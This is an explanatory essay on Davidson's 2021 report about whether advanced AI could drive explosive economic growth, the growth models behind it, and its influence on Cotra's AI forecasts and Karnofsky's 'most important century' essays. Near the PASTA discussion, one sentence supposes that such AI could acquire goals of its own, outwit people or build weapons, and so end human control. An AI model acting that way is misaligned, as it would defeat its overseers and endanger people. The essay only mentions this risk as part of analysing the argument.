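# How the 2021 explosive-growth report shaped the "most important century" argument and later models of AI takeoff

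## The growth economics behind the argument

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), published *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* in June 2021. He examined how likely the world economy is to grow by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent pace, at some point before 2100. He called this "explosive growth" and judged it plausible but far from certain. The report supported Open Philanthropy's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. It also influenced "The Most Important Century", a series of essays by his colleague Holden Karnofsky, and later models of how fast AI might develop.

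Davidson built the report mainly on growth economics, the study of why output rises over decades and centuries, and took little from computer science. The central ideas he used date from the 1990s.

### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year. It equals world population multiplied by average income, so growth in either raises it.

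A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. The series 100, 110, 121, 133, 146 grows by 10% at each step. Growth is super-exponential when that percentage also rises, as in 100, 110, 132, 172, 240, where the increases are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If both patterns continue, the first series reaches 259 at the tenth step and the second reaches about 6,700.

Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives a rough doubling time in years. An economy growing 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing 0.03% a year takes more than 2,000 years.

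The puzzle is that economic history contains both patterns. Income per person at the frontier, meaning the countries with the most advanced technology and highest incomes, has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2021), starts from this fact. The United States is usually used to represent the frontier, and its growth has been only approximately steady. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, put it at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Growth in England and Western Europe has been less steady.

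Over the long run, by contrast, GWP growth has sped up. In the data Davidson took from his colleague David Roodman, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Scholars still argue about how much of the ancient data is guesswork, but few doubt that growth was once far slower than it is now.

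Extending the frontier trend to 2100 gives continued growth of 2% a year, while extending the GWP trend gives 30% growth within a few decades. Part of the gap arises because the frontier series measures income per person, while GWP also reflects population growth. But growth in income per person in the United States, England and France also sped up over the longer run, so population can't explain the whole gap. A good theory has to account for both the acceleration over millennia and the plateau that followed.

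### Capital, labor and technology

Growth models begin with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The usual one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labor, and A is the level of technology, which scales up what capital and labor produce. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and economists often set it near one third.

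With α at one third, doubling the machines while holding workers and technology fixed raises output by only 26%. Doubling them again raises output by another 26% but takes twice as many additional machines. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, and it happens because the workers are already busy with the machines they have. Doubling both machines and workers, however, doubles output.

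The formula also makes an assumption about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace people. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and a laundry responds by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 5% more, because somebody still has to sort and fold, the elasticity is 0.5.

An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. The table below shows a laundry with a single worker, who washes 100 shirts a day with one machine. It uses the standard formula for a fixed elasticity, Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where the elasticity equals 1/(1−ρ).

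| Machines | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 shirts | 100 shirts | 100 shirts |
| 100 | 198 | 1,000 | 3,025 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 255,025 |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labor is below 1, the lone worker limits the business to 200 shirts, however many machines the owner buys. If it is above 1, output keeps rising as the owner adds machines, and the worker hardly matters. In a Cobb-Douglas model the elasticity is exactly 1, so each extra machine adds output, but less than the one before.

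### Inputs that grow when output grows

Davidson uses a term from the growth literature, calling an input accumulable if more output leads to more of that input. Capital is the obvious example. Firms and governments invest part of each year's output in new machines, which raise output and so increase the next year's investment.

Whether a loop like this speeds up, holds steady or fades depends on returns to scale. Davidson gives a simple example in which society invests a fixed share of output and capital is the only input, so Y = K^m, where Y is output, K is capital and m is the strength of the loop. If m is below 1, doubling capital less than doubles output, so investment doesn't keep pace with capital and growth slows. If m equals 1, growth is exponential. If m is above 1, doubling capital more than doubles output and growth accelerates.

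With m = 1.5, for instance, each doubling of capital takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, about 3.4 times the length of the first. This is why models of accelerating growth often contain a date at which output becomes infinite. The sensible interpretation is that the equation must stop describing the world before that date.

An economy whose only accumulable input is ordinary capital has m of about one third, which is far too low. Older models therefore treated technology and population as exogenous, meaning that the modeler sets their growth outside the model. In the long run, income per person then grows exactly as fast as technology, but the model doesn't explain why technology grows. An endogenous model is meant to explain that growth too.

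### Why ideas are different

The economist Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), identified non-rival designs as the missing source of increasing returns. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, as with a machine or an hour of work. A design is non-rival because any number of factories can use it at once. Human skill is rival because it is tied to a body. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while copying a blueprint costs next to nothing.

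Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has "trillion", which looks like a slip.) To double production, the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design.

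If the firm also doubles the engineering time, and 20,000 hours yield a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories produce 6 million megabytes, three times the original amount from twice the inputs.

Copying every factory and worker doubles output even if the stock of ideas stays the same, so improving ideas as well more than doubles it. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling A, K and L together multiplies Y by four. Returns are constant to the rival inputs, K and L, and increasing to rival inputs and ideas together. Jones points out that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the number per person, so a larger population that finds more ideas makes everybody richer.

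### Where ideas come from, and why they get harder to find

Romer's own model had an awkward implication. If a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed percentage improvement each year, then doubling the researchers should double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version, now called the semi-endogenous growth model. Its core is one equation:

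dA/dt = δ·A^φ·R^λ

The left side is the amount of new technology that arrives per unit of time. R is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress, and below 1 some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent φ is the effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones. A positive φ means that old knowledge makes researchers more productive, as calculus did for physicists, and a negative φ means that earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

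Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δ·R^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ

Romer assumes φ = 1, which makes β zero and removes the denominator. In Jones's model φ is below 1 and β is positive, so every advance in A makes the next percentage gain harder. With a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls toward zero. Growth stays steady when the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. The workforce can't outgrow the population forever, so long-run growth in income per person depends on population growth.

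*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence. It compares research effort with the resulting progress, first across the whole American economy and then product by product. If β were zero, productivity growth should rise with research effort. Instead, research effort rose steeply while productivity growth stayed flat or fell.

Computer chips are the clearest example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a growth rate of around 35% a year. Sustaining that rate eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Bloom and colleagues found that growth also required increasing research effort for crops, medical technologies and individual firms.

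The size of the effect varies widely. Jones reports that β is about 0.2 for chips, about 3 for the US economy as a whole (taking λ as 1), and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. The ratio λ/β, called "returns to research" or r, is the number of times technology doubles in the long run when research input doubles. On these figures, r is about 5 for chips and about one third for the economy as a whole, so doubling research input would eventually make chips about 32 times denser but raise economy-wide technology by only about a quarter.

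These estimates are uncertain because they depend on who counts as a researcher. Jones suspects that the usual counts miss a lot, such as the effort that goes into starting a firm, and it is unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research to include when explaining American growth. In a rival family of models, β is zero for each product line and new product lines absorb the additional researchers, but the product-level evidence counts against this. Davidson put about 75% probability on population growth being the ultimate explanation of the recent steady trend.

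### The link that broke around 1880

For most of history, population was accumulable because food was scarce, so more output meant more food and more surviving children. Combined with non-rival ideas, this produces the ideas feedback loop: more ideas lead to more output, which supports more people, who find more ideas.

In a companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson used invented numbers to illustrate how growth can accelerate without people becoming cleverer. Suppose every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small early population might need 3,000 years to come up with 100 ideas. The doubled population has more people thinking, so it might need 1,000 years for the next 100, and the population after that might need 300.

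The economist Michael Kremer tested the idea in 1993 on five regions that had developed in isolation. Their technological rank in 1500 exactly matched their population rank in 10,000 BCE. The match is striking, but it rests on only five data points, and Davidson notes that other advantages could explain some of the ranking. Eurasia, for example, seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasize a one-off change in the structure of the economy around the industrial revolution.

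Then rising output stopped speeding up population growth, with the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates fall first. In Western Europe they began to decline nearly a century before birth rates did, and the population grew rapidly in between. Higher incomes still raised population growth in Germany in 1816–1870, according to *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of German wages and vital records.

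In *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth*, the economist Oded Galor dates the abrupt fall in births to the 1870s, when fertility dropped in several Western European countries at once. Within 50 years, fertility there had fallen by more than 30%. Population growth in Latin America and Asia slowed only in the last decades of the twentieth century. In *The Demographic Transition* (2012), Galor concluded that the main trigger for the fall in births was rising demand for human capital (workers' education and skills).

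After that, additional output in the rich countries made people richer and better schooled instead of more numerous. Higher output still increased capital and technology, but it no longer increased population, and on realistic estimates of β, capital and technology alone are too weak to make growth accelerate. This fits the plateau in growth at the frontier. It is also consistent with population and research growing after 1900 while income growth held at 2%, because in the semi-endogenous model steady income growth requires a growing research workforce.

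The same model implies that growth will slow. Jones splits the 2% annual growth of American income per person since 1950 into five sources. Rising education and skill account for about 0.5 percentage points, a larger share of people in work for 0.2, better matching of people and resources to jobs for 0.3, and a growing share of the population doing research for 0.7. Population growth provides the last 0.3. It is the only source that can continue indefinitely, since years of schooling and the share of people doing research, for example, can't rise forever. In *One Cold Link*, a blog post about the paper, Holden Karnofsky highlighted the implication that growth in living standards would eventually fall from 2% a year to 0.3%. If the population shrinks, living standards in the model level off.

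## What the report did for Open Philanthropy's AI forecasts

Davidson wrote the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy's "worldview investigations" research program, which covered beliefs that shaped how the organization divided its money and that a sensible outsider might reject. Karnofsky's example in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* was the belief that there was a nontrivial chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI with enormous effects on the world, by 2036. Researchers would work through the arguments for and against each belief and write them up so that outsiders could look for mistakes. Karnofsky said he would count a change of mind as a major benefit.

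A lot of Open Philanthropy's spending depended on its AI forecasts. It recommended more than $200 million in grants in 2019, and thought it reasonably likely that over half of its capital would eventually go to "long-termist" giving, which aims to improve civilization's long-run prospects. The case for spending that money on AI risks was strong if transformative AI might arrive within a few decades, but much weaker if it was centuries away.

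The research was harder than Karnofsky expected. The questions drew on several academic fields but didn't match the methods of any one, so each analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming an expert in any. The team therefore dropped its other AI questions and worked only on whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. It hired one person for this work in 2019, Davidson.

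### The companion reports

Karnofsky listed the first results in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, and Ajeya Cotra had drawn on his estimate for her "biological anchors" report, a draft forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. She asked what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when that would become cheap enough for somebody to try. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe the output of her forecasting model as the probability that the necessary computation is attainable in a given year.

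Davidson's earlier report used an approach he called "semi-informative priors". He deliberately ignored how AI systems work and considered only how long people had been trying to build such AI, how many researchers and how much computation they had devoted to it, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded yet. This gave a check on Cotra's forecast that didn't depend on comparisons with the brain.

Karnofsky later compiled the results in *AI Timelines*, alongside those of a survey of AI researchers. He treated the figures as comparable, although the researchers had been forecasting "human-level machine intelligence".

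| Method | By 2036 | Mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |

The biological anchors forecast and the semi-informative priors give similar probabilities for 2036 but very different ones for 2100. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky relied on Cotra's biological anchors forecast, which he found the most informative. He read the semi-informative priors more loosely, as a reminder that the field of AI is young and investment in it is rising fast, so the early arrival of transformative AI shouldn't be too surprising.

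David Roodman's report was about economic growth and made no forecast of AI. He fitted a model to thousands of years of GWP data and extended the curve. Davidson reports that the model's median date for the first year of explosive growth was 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. However, the model relies on a link from output to population that broke around 1880. Roodman's report had no outside review of its own, but economists did review Davidson's report, which used much of Roodman's analysis.

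### How a growth forecast could have ruled out Cotra's

Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, so her forecast of when it would arrive was also a forecast of when the world economy would speed up. She put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100.

Cotra's definition of transformative AI left her forecast open to an objection based only on economic growth. An economist who is 99% sure that GWP will grow at about 3% a year until 2100 can give transformative AI, by that definition, a probability of at most 1%. If the economist's confidence is justified, Cotra's 80% is wrong, whether or not anyone finds the flaw in her argument about brains and computation.

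In the most comprehensive recent survey of expert opinion on growth to 2100 that Davidson found, every respondent thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. The mean forecast was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The answers fitted normal distributions, which would put the chance of explosive growth far below 1%.

He gave several reasons not to treat the survey as decisive. The respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The organizers showed them growth data for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, but told them nothing about the much longer acceleration or about advanced AI. Respondents also could not comment on outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, which would have included explosive growth.

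The growth models that economists use for long-range projections didn't settle the matter either. Most of those Davidson examined treat technology as exogenous and assume it grows steadily, so they add no evidence beyond the trend already in the data. The semi-endogenous models predict a slowdown if AI doesn't arrive, but they typically produce accelerating growth if AI can replace human workers. More output would then pay for more AI workers, who would find more ideas, much as a growing population did before 1880.

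### What the conclusion allowed

Davidson concluded that economic considerations "don't provide a good reason to dismiss the possibility of [transformative AI]" this century. He added that, from one plausible economic perspective, sufficiently advanced AI would be expected to cause explosive growth.

That removes an objection to Cotra's forecast but doesn't confirm it. Growth economics, as Davidson used it, describes what happens once AI can do people's work, but is little help in predicting when that will be. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a draft, the economist Anton Korinek agreed that the existing growth process can't predict the arrival of transformative AI. He wrote that such a prediction would require finding some slow process by which technology had been getting better at substituting for labor over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of one in the data. He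 thought the models were most useful for identifying a condition to watch, namely whether the economy is moving toward increasing returns to the inputs it can accumulate.

The dates therefore had to come from Carlsmith and Cotra. Cotra's model estimates when enough computation will be available to train a very capable system, but her definition also requires the economy to take off. In the companion blog post, Davidson gives Cotra's 80% by 2100 first as the probability of human-level AI and then as the probability of AI that drives growth of 20–30%. He warns that definitions of human-level AI differ slightly between forecasts, but the two probabilities are equal only if human-level AI is certain to produce that growth.

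Davidson put the probability of growth above 30% by 2100 at only about 30%. If Cotra's 80% is the chance of human-level AI, and there is an even chance that very fast growth follows, then the probability of transformative AI, as defined by growth, is 40%. Part of the difference between 80% and 30% comes from Davidson's higher growth threshold and his lower probability of AI arriving by 2100. Still, Davidson thought that AI able to replace workers might not lead to explosive growth, and anyone who agreed would have had reason to lower Cotra's number.

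Besides the timing of AI's effects, Open Philanthropy wanted to know how large they might be, since larger effects strengthen the case for working on the risks. The report gave evidence that they could be very large by arguing that a growing supply of AI workers could plausibly make growth ten times faster.

The report wasn't an independent audit, since Karnofsky prompted the investigation and Cotra gave Davidson extensive guidance throughout. The outside reviews partly make up for this. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, called the report balanced, but Korinek questioned the measure the whole report relied on.

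### Korinek's objection to GWP

GWP counts final goods, which are the things people consume plus capital goods such as factories and server farms. It leaves out intermediate goods, which firms use up in making something else. Korinek pointed out that these conventions put human beings at the center. The server farm that runs an AI system counts toward GWP when somebody builds it, but most of what the system then uses, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as intermediate.

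Korinek illustrated the problem with two islands. Humans on one sell oil to AIs on the other. The AIs' technology doubles every year, and they sell the humans amazing services, but these make up only a small part of what humans buy. Energy also gets more expensive for the humans, which cancels some of the gain. Human GDP rises modestly while a measure of the AIs' own output almost doubles every year, and Korinek thought this could go on indefinitely.

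If, for illustration, AI services were 3% of human spending and their quantity doubled in a year, they would add about three percentage points to that year's growth, before subtracting the effect of higher energy prices. Even an extraordinary technology would therefore barely stand out in the statistics. Korinek went further and said that real human GDP might fall if AI systems drove up the price of scarce resources. He described an AI takeoff alongside relative stagnation in the human economy as one of his central scenarios.

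This is a more serious problem for the growth-based definition than a dispute about thresholds would be. In Korinek's scenario there is no transformative AI in Cotra's sense, however capable the AI systems are. A convincing forecast of 3% growth would rule out her 80%, but powerful and dangerous AI would still be possible, and that possibility is surely what matters to an organization concerned with the risks.

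Davidson published the review with notes on what he had changed. At Korinek's suggestion he rewrote the argument in terms of increasing returns to accumulable inputs generally, where the draft had concentrated on capital and labor. He clarified the distinction between exogenous and endogenous growth. He also made it plainer that all the growth models might leave out something important, after Korinek warned against extrapolating from patterns that nobody fully understands. (Korinek's comparison was the size of animals: somebody who extended the trend up to the dinosaurs would expect creatures tall enough to touch the moon.)

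No note responds to the point about GWP, and the published report still defines explosive growth by it. Korinek's idea does appear in a footnote, where Davidson calls it an "intriguing possibility" that a virtual AI economy might grow at 30% while the human economy doesn't. But the footnote belongs to a list of reasons to think 30% growth is achievable, whereas Korinek had raised the scenario as a reason to doubt that the change would show up in GWP at all.

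### Effects on grants

Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk well before 2021. Its list of key staff writings on AI begins with a 2015 report on the cause, and in 2019 it made a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. So the 2021 report can't have started this giving, though it may have made the organization more confident in it.

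There is little direct evidence of the report's influence at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote that the organization produced its forecasting reports to inform its long-termist grantmaking. Davidson wrote that his research was relevant to how much to prioritize AI risk relative to other areas, and to choices within AI risk. Neither named a grant that the report changed.

The evidence is clearer for research funding. Open Philanthropy gave $188,558 to Epoch, an organization that studies trends in machine learning, for "worldview investigations" related to AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*. It also supported a 2023 project meant to build on Davidson's analysis with a fuller assessment of the case for explosive growth. These grants show that Open Philanthropy was interested in continuing the inquiry, but they are little evidence of whether the original report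 moved money between causes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has claimed that the forecasts had a large and harmful influence. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, from December 2025, he wrote that Open Philanthropy's mistaken timelines, centered on Cotra's report, "were in control of funding". He presented this as a belief he wanted others to check, so it is weak evidence on its own. It is also in tension with the organization's later position that it had no house view on AI timelines. If he is right about Cotra's report, Davidson's report would have had an indirect effect by removing one reason to doubt hers.

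Open Philanthropy kept asking for criticism. In March 2023 it launched the AI Worldviews Contest, which Jason Schukraft (2023) described as a search for considerations that could change the organization's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest drew 135 submissions, and the winners shared $225,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). The contest covered far more than growth, and its stated purpose did not single out Davidson's report.

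### Cotra's later revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%, and by 2050 from about 50% to about 60%.

The biggest reason was that she lowered the bar for what the AI had to do. She had been picturing a system that could do almost all the work of remote workers, especially scientific research. She now thought a system that automated most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because it would speed up the development of better systems. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to get from that point to an AI scientist, and AI made their field progress ten times faster, they would need about one year.

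Even her revised dates may be too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises many of her original assumptions but concludes that a forecast centered on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

The change also gave growth economics a different role in the forecast. In Cotra's newer picture, AI first accelerates AI research, the improved systems then automate science more broadly, and technological progress across the economy takes off only after that. Davidson's 2021 report dealt mainly with the economy-wide stage, so it was much less useful for checking whether the earlier acceleration would happen.

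## How Karnofsky used the report to argue for a most important century

On July 20, 2021, less than a month after Davidson's report came out, Karnofsky brought its economics to a wider audience in *The Duplicator*, the second essay in his "Most Important Century" series. In it, he asked what would happen to the world economy if people could copy themselves.

The weaker form of the series' claim is that AI that can automate science may arrive this century and soon lead to a world in which human beings as we know them are no longer the main force. In the stronger form, whatever takes over also builds a stable civilization across the galaxy that lasts for billions of years, and people alive now have the last chance to influence what it is like. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he was motivated largely by a feeling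 that he and his colleagues were making very big decisions based on this belief.

### The Duplicator

Karnofsky took the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, where Calvin walks in and two Calvins walk out. He assumed that it could copy anybody any number of times, at some cost per copy. A copy starts with the original's memories and skills, whereas a clone starts as a baby. He used a fantasy machine to keep the argument simple and left AI for later essays.

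Some of the gain would come from copying people with rare skills. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for. That would make the economy more productive, but it wouldn't keep raising the growth rate. To argue that growth would keep accelerating, Karnofsky relied on the ideas feedback loop and adapted a table from Davidson's report. Davidson's version ends with a deliberately extreme scenario in which Google announces robots that can do anything a human laborer can, for less money.

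| Period | What more output leads to, in Davidson's table | What more output leads to, in Karnofsky's table | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until about 1880 | More people | More people | Accelerating |
| Since then | Richer people | Richer people | Roughly constant |
| With the new technology | More AI systems | More copied people | Accelerating |

Karnofsky argued that the Duplicator would matter so much because it would let a society use its wealth to make more workers. Richer societies don't automatically produce more workers today, because raising a child to working age takes years of someone's time and energy.

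Karnofsky gave a numerical example in a footnote. A hundred people produce 100 units of output in the first year, one each. Making one new copy of a person takes 10 units. The hundred people also have five ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. The table below continues the example, assuming that the number of ideas grows in proportion to the number of people and that each idea adds 1%. The last column shows the same hundred people having five ideas a year without a Duplicator.

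| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth over previous year | Output without copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 116 | 15.5% | 105 |
| 3 | 122 | 1.11 | 135 | 16.6% | 110 |
| 4 | 135 | 1.18 | 159 | 17.8% | 116 |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 19.3% | 122 |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 32.9% | 155 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,429 | 97.2% | 198 |

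Without copying, the economy grows by 5% every year. With copying, growth passes Davidson's 30% threshold in year 10, and output almost doubles between years 14 and 15. Each person's work pays for a tenth of a copy in year 1 and a fifth of a copy in year 10, so the population grows faster and faster. Karnofsky ran his spreadsheet until the numbers were too large for it. A version with steady population growth ran for about 1,000 years without that problem.

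The example's assumptions are generous. Copies never wear out or need feeding, and people are the only input, so twice as many people always produce twice as much. Every idea is also worth the same 1% forever, although Karnofsky acknowledged in another footnote that ideas may get harder to find. If they get harder at the rate Jones estimated for the whole American economy, a β of 3, productivity growth falls from 5% to about 4.2% by year 8 and recovers only because the number of people having ideas is rising so quickly. Total growth still accelerates, but it reaches 30% in year 21 instead of year 10. Harder ideas therefore delay explosive growth in this example but don't prevent it, and Davidson gave much the same answer to people who thought diminishing returns to research would rule it out.

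Over the past century, the world economy has doubled every few decades. Karnofsky guessed that a real Duplicator might let it double every year or every month until natural resources limited its growth.

### Digital people and PASTA

Karnofsky then replaced the imaginary machine with technologies that might exist. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* considers detailed computer simulations of people. Someone could copy a digital person exactly, run the copy thousands or millions of times faster than a human, or slow it down to save money. A digital person could also split into hundreds of copies to try different solutions to one problem and keep only the most successful.

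Although digital people would lack bodies to do physical work, Karnofsky argued that they wouldn't need to do every job. They would only need to increase the supply of computers, because more computers would mean more digital people. That would take metal, research, manufacturing and energy. Digital people could do the research themselves and, in principle, design and direct robots to do the mining and factory work.

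This essay also supplied the stronger half of his claim, that the changes could be permanent, an idea that doesn't come from Davidson. Digital people wouldn't age, and whoever controlled their community's software could program it to block certain changes, such as a change of ruler. If the community had spread to distant stars, it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to interfere. Faster growth would bring such a world about sooner, but the possibility of permanence makes that century more important than other centuries of rapid change.

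Karnofsky brought AI into the argument in August 2021 with *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He defined PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection. He imagined developers training separate systems to write papers, criticize designs or judge whether an idea was original, and then training others to manage them. He chose the term partly to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence", since he thought something narrower would be enough.

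In PASTA's version of the loop, AI systems produce ideas, including ideas for making more and better AI systems, which then produce more ideas. Computers already help with research, but Karnofsky argued that they don't set off this loop because people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly.

PASTA can do less than the robots in Davidson's scenario, which replace workers everywhere. Karnofsky's argument therefore relies on a narrower claim he cited from the report, that fully automating research would be enough for explosive growth even if people still produced the goods. In the report's main text, however, Davidson thought explosive growth would need much faster automation across a very wide range of tasks, including producing goods and services, doing research and adopting new technology. An AI scientist could design a better chip factory in an afternoon,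 but people or machines would have to build it before the number of AI scientists could rise. The robots in the digital people essay could do that work, but the AI would have to invent them first.

Davidson asked about GWP, while Karnofsky was mainly interested in an explosion of science and technology, so Korinek's worry that an AI boom might barely show up in GWP is less of a problem for his argument. PASTA could also end human control without any boom, because its training might leave it with goals of its own, and it might be able to outwit people or build weapons to achieve them.

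### Why 2% growth can't last

In *This Can't Go On*, which came between those essays, Karnofsky argued against the idea that growth of a few percent a year is normal and that anyone predicting something else has to explain why. He calculated that if the economy grew 2% a year, roughly the recent American rate, for 8,200 years, it would double about 234 times and grow to 3×10^70 times its present size.

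The Milky Way probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in 8,200 years without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20 years.

This calculation compares value with matter, and people can value things more highly without using more atoms. Karnofsky accepted that an economy might get that much value out of each atom, but thought this would require a more radical transformation than anything in human history. He also cited a calculation that energy use growing 2.3% a year would use the entire output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

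Karnofsky concluded that growth must eventually stagnate, explode or collapse. Davidson had found both stagnation and explosion plausible, and Karnofsky added the possibility of collapse from a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He also argued that this century is likely to be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries there will ever be.

None of this shows that anything unusual will happen by 2100. An economy could grow at 2% a year for another 7,000 years without reaching the limit. Jones's work gives a better reason to expect growth to change fairly soon, but his model predicts a slowdown. The essay is more useful as a reply to people who treat steady growth as a law of nature.

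### The burden of proof

Karnofsky knew that his claim sounded absurd, and it had struck him that way too. In his Cold Takes post on the burden of proof, published on August 17, 2021, he tried to explain this reaction. He suggested that when people call a claim "too wild", they usually have in mind some simple way of looking at things that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her company will be the next Google may have a convincing plan, but almost no startups become Google.

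The objection that had troubled Karnofsky most was that, among so many centuries, any one is unlikely to be the most important. If humanity has existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries and will last about as long again, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replied that if humanity does spread through the galaxy, it will probably start within the next 100,000 years. That leaves about 1,000 candidate centuries, each with roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance before considering AI. His own estimate for this century was 15–30%, at least 150 times higher. He hoped to justify the difference with evidence that this century is unusual, including its rapid growth and the fact that AI research began only in the 1950s.

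Karnofsky used Davidson's report to answer the objection that PASTA might imply growth of 100% a year or more, when the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two centuries and growth in rich countries isn't speeding up. He thought this was a reasonable point, and it made him especially doubtful about forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. But he answered that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history as a whole, and he quoted Davidson's conclusion that "the possibilities for long-run growth are wide open". As with Cotra's forecast, the report's role was to show that a growth trend couldn't settle the question without looking at AI.

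Karnofsky went a little further when he cited Roodman's projection of explosive growth by "2043–2065" and called it not too far from his own probabilities. (2043 is the model's median date, and 2065 is the end of its 80% range, which begins in 2034.) He suggested that the steady growth of the past two centuries could be a "blip" and that new technology would soon end it by restoring the feedback loop. But the loop can only be restored if the technology arrives. The historical growth curve shows what might happen after AI replaces human workers, so it can't be evidence that AI will replace them by 2065. Karnofsky said he was offering the projection as a perspective on the burden of proof and didn't treat it as his main forecast.

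### Multiplying out the probabilities

In the same post, Karnofsky presented the argument as a chain of probabilities. He gave about a two-thirds chance of AI resembling PASTA by 2100. If it arrived, he saw at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them would be able to create a stable civilization across the galaxy.

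Multiplying the first two figures gives at least 1 in 3 (33%) for the weaker form of the claim, and including the third gives at least 1 in 6 (17%) for the stronger form. Karnofsky's "15–30%" probably comes from these results. The range looks slightly low for his stated beliefs, since he called the conditional probabilities minimums.

Davidson's probabilities in the report were also minimums. He put more than 30% on AI that can replace human workers arriving in time, and more than one third on explosive growth following if it does, which gives more than 10% overall. His best guess for explosive growth was about 30%. The report's 10% and Karnofsky's two thirds are probabilities of different events, so the gap between them doesn't show that Karnofsky was far more excited than Davidson.

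| Event by 2100 | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can automate scientific progress | About 67% | Karnofsky |
| The same, and humans soon stop being the main force | At least 33% | Karnofsky |
| The same, and a stable galaxy-wide civilization becomes possible | At least 17% | Karnofsky |
| AI that can replace human workers, in time to affect growth | More than 30% | Davidson |
| World output grows by more than 30% in a year | More than 10% | Davidson |

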